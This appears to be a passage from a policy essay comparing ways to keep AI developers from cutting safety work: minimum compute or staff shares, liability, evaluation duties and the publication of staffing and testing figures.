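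A minimum share for safety is a simple rule to state. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. Unlike OpenAI's pledge to Superalignment, a minimum share provides more resources as the company grows. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so the amount of safety research that a constant 5% supports doubles too.

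Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capability research. The exception matters because genuine safety research can have that effect. Inspectors can also measure computing power much more easily than they can tell the two kinds of research apart, so a company might meet its share by relabelling capability projects as safety research. The model rests on assumed risks and covers computing power, not staff.

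A minimum share would also miss the cut in the invented case if the developer spent the five biologists' salaries on processors for other safety research. A minimum share of staff could miss a cut when the whole company shrinks. X's trust and safety staff, counting contractors, probably shrank by a smaller proportion than the company as a whole, so the share working on safety may have risen.

Liability would let the developer cut the red team without asking anyone, but make it pay if harm followed. In principle, this penalizes only bad cuts. But victims would have to show that the cut caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody knows what the missing testers would have found, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability therefore suits harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as misuse of personal data.

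An evaluation duty would strengthen liability, because a court could read the assessment and the objections to it. Company lawyers might then tell employees not to write down their doubts. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI incidents, like the one in aviation. Lawmakers could adopt part of that idea by barring courts from using an employee's recorded objection against the company, while still letting them examine the decision.

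Publishing staffing and testing figures would be the least burdensome requirement. Such figures would have shown how many reviewers Meta still had, and how many people worked on security at Anthropic before it moved 150 engineers to that work. The choice of figure matters, because in the invented case headcount falls by 42% while tester-weeks fall by 81%. Readers couldn't tell from either number whether automation had made up for the cut, but a regulator could use the figures to decide which companies to ask for an assessment.
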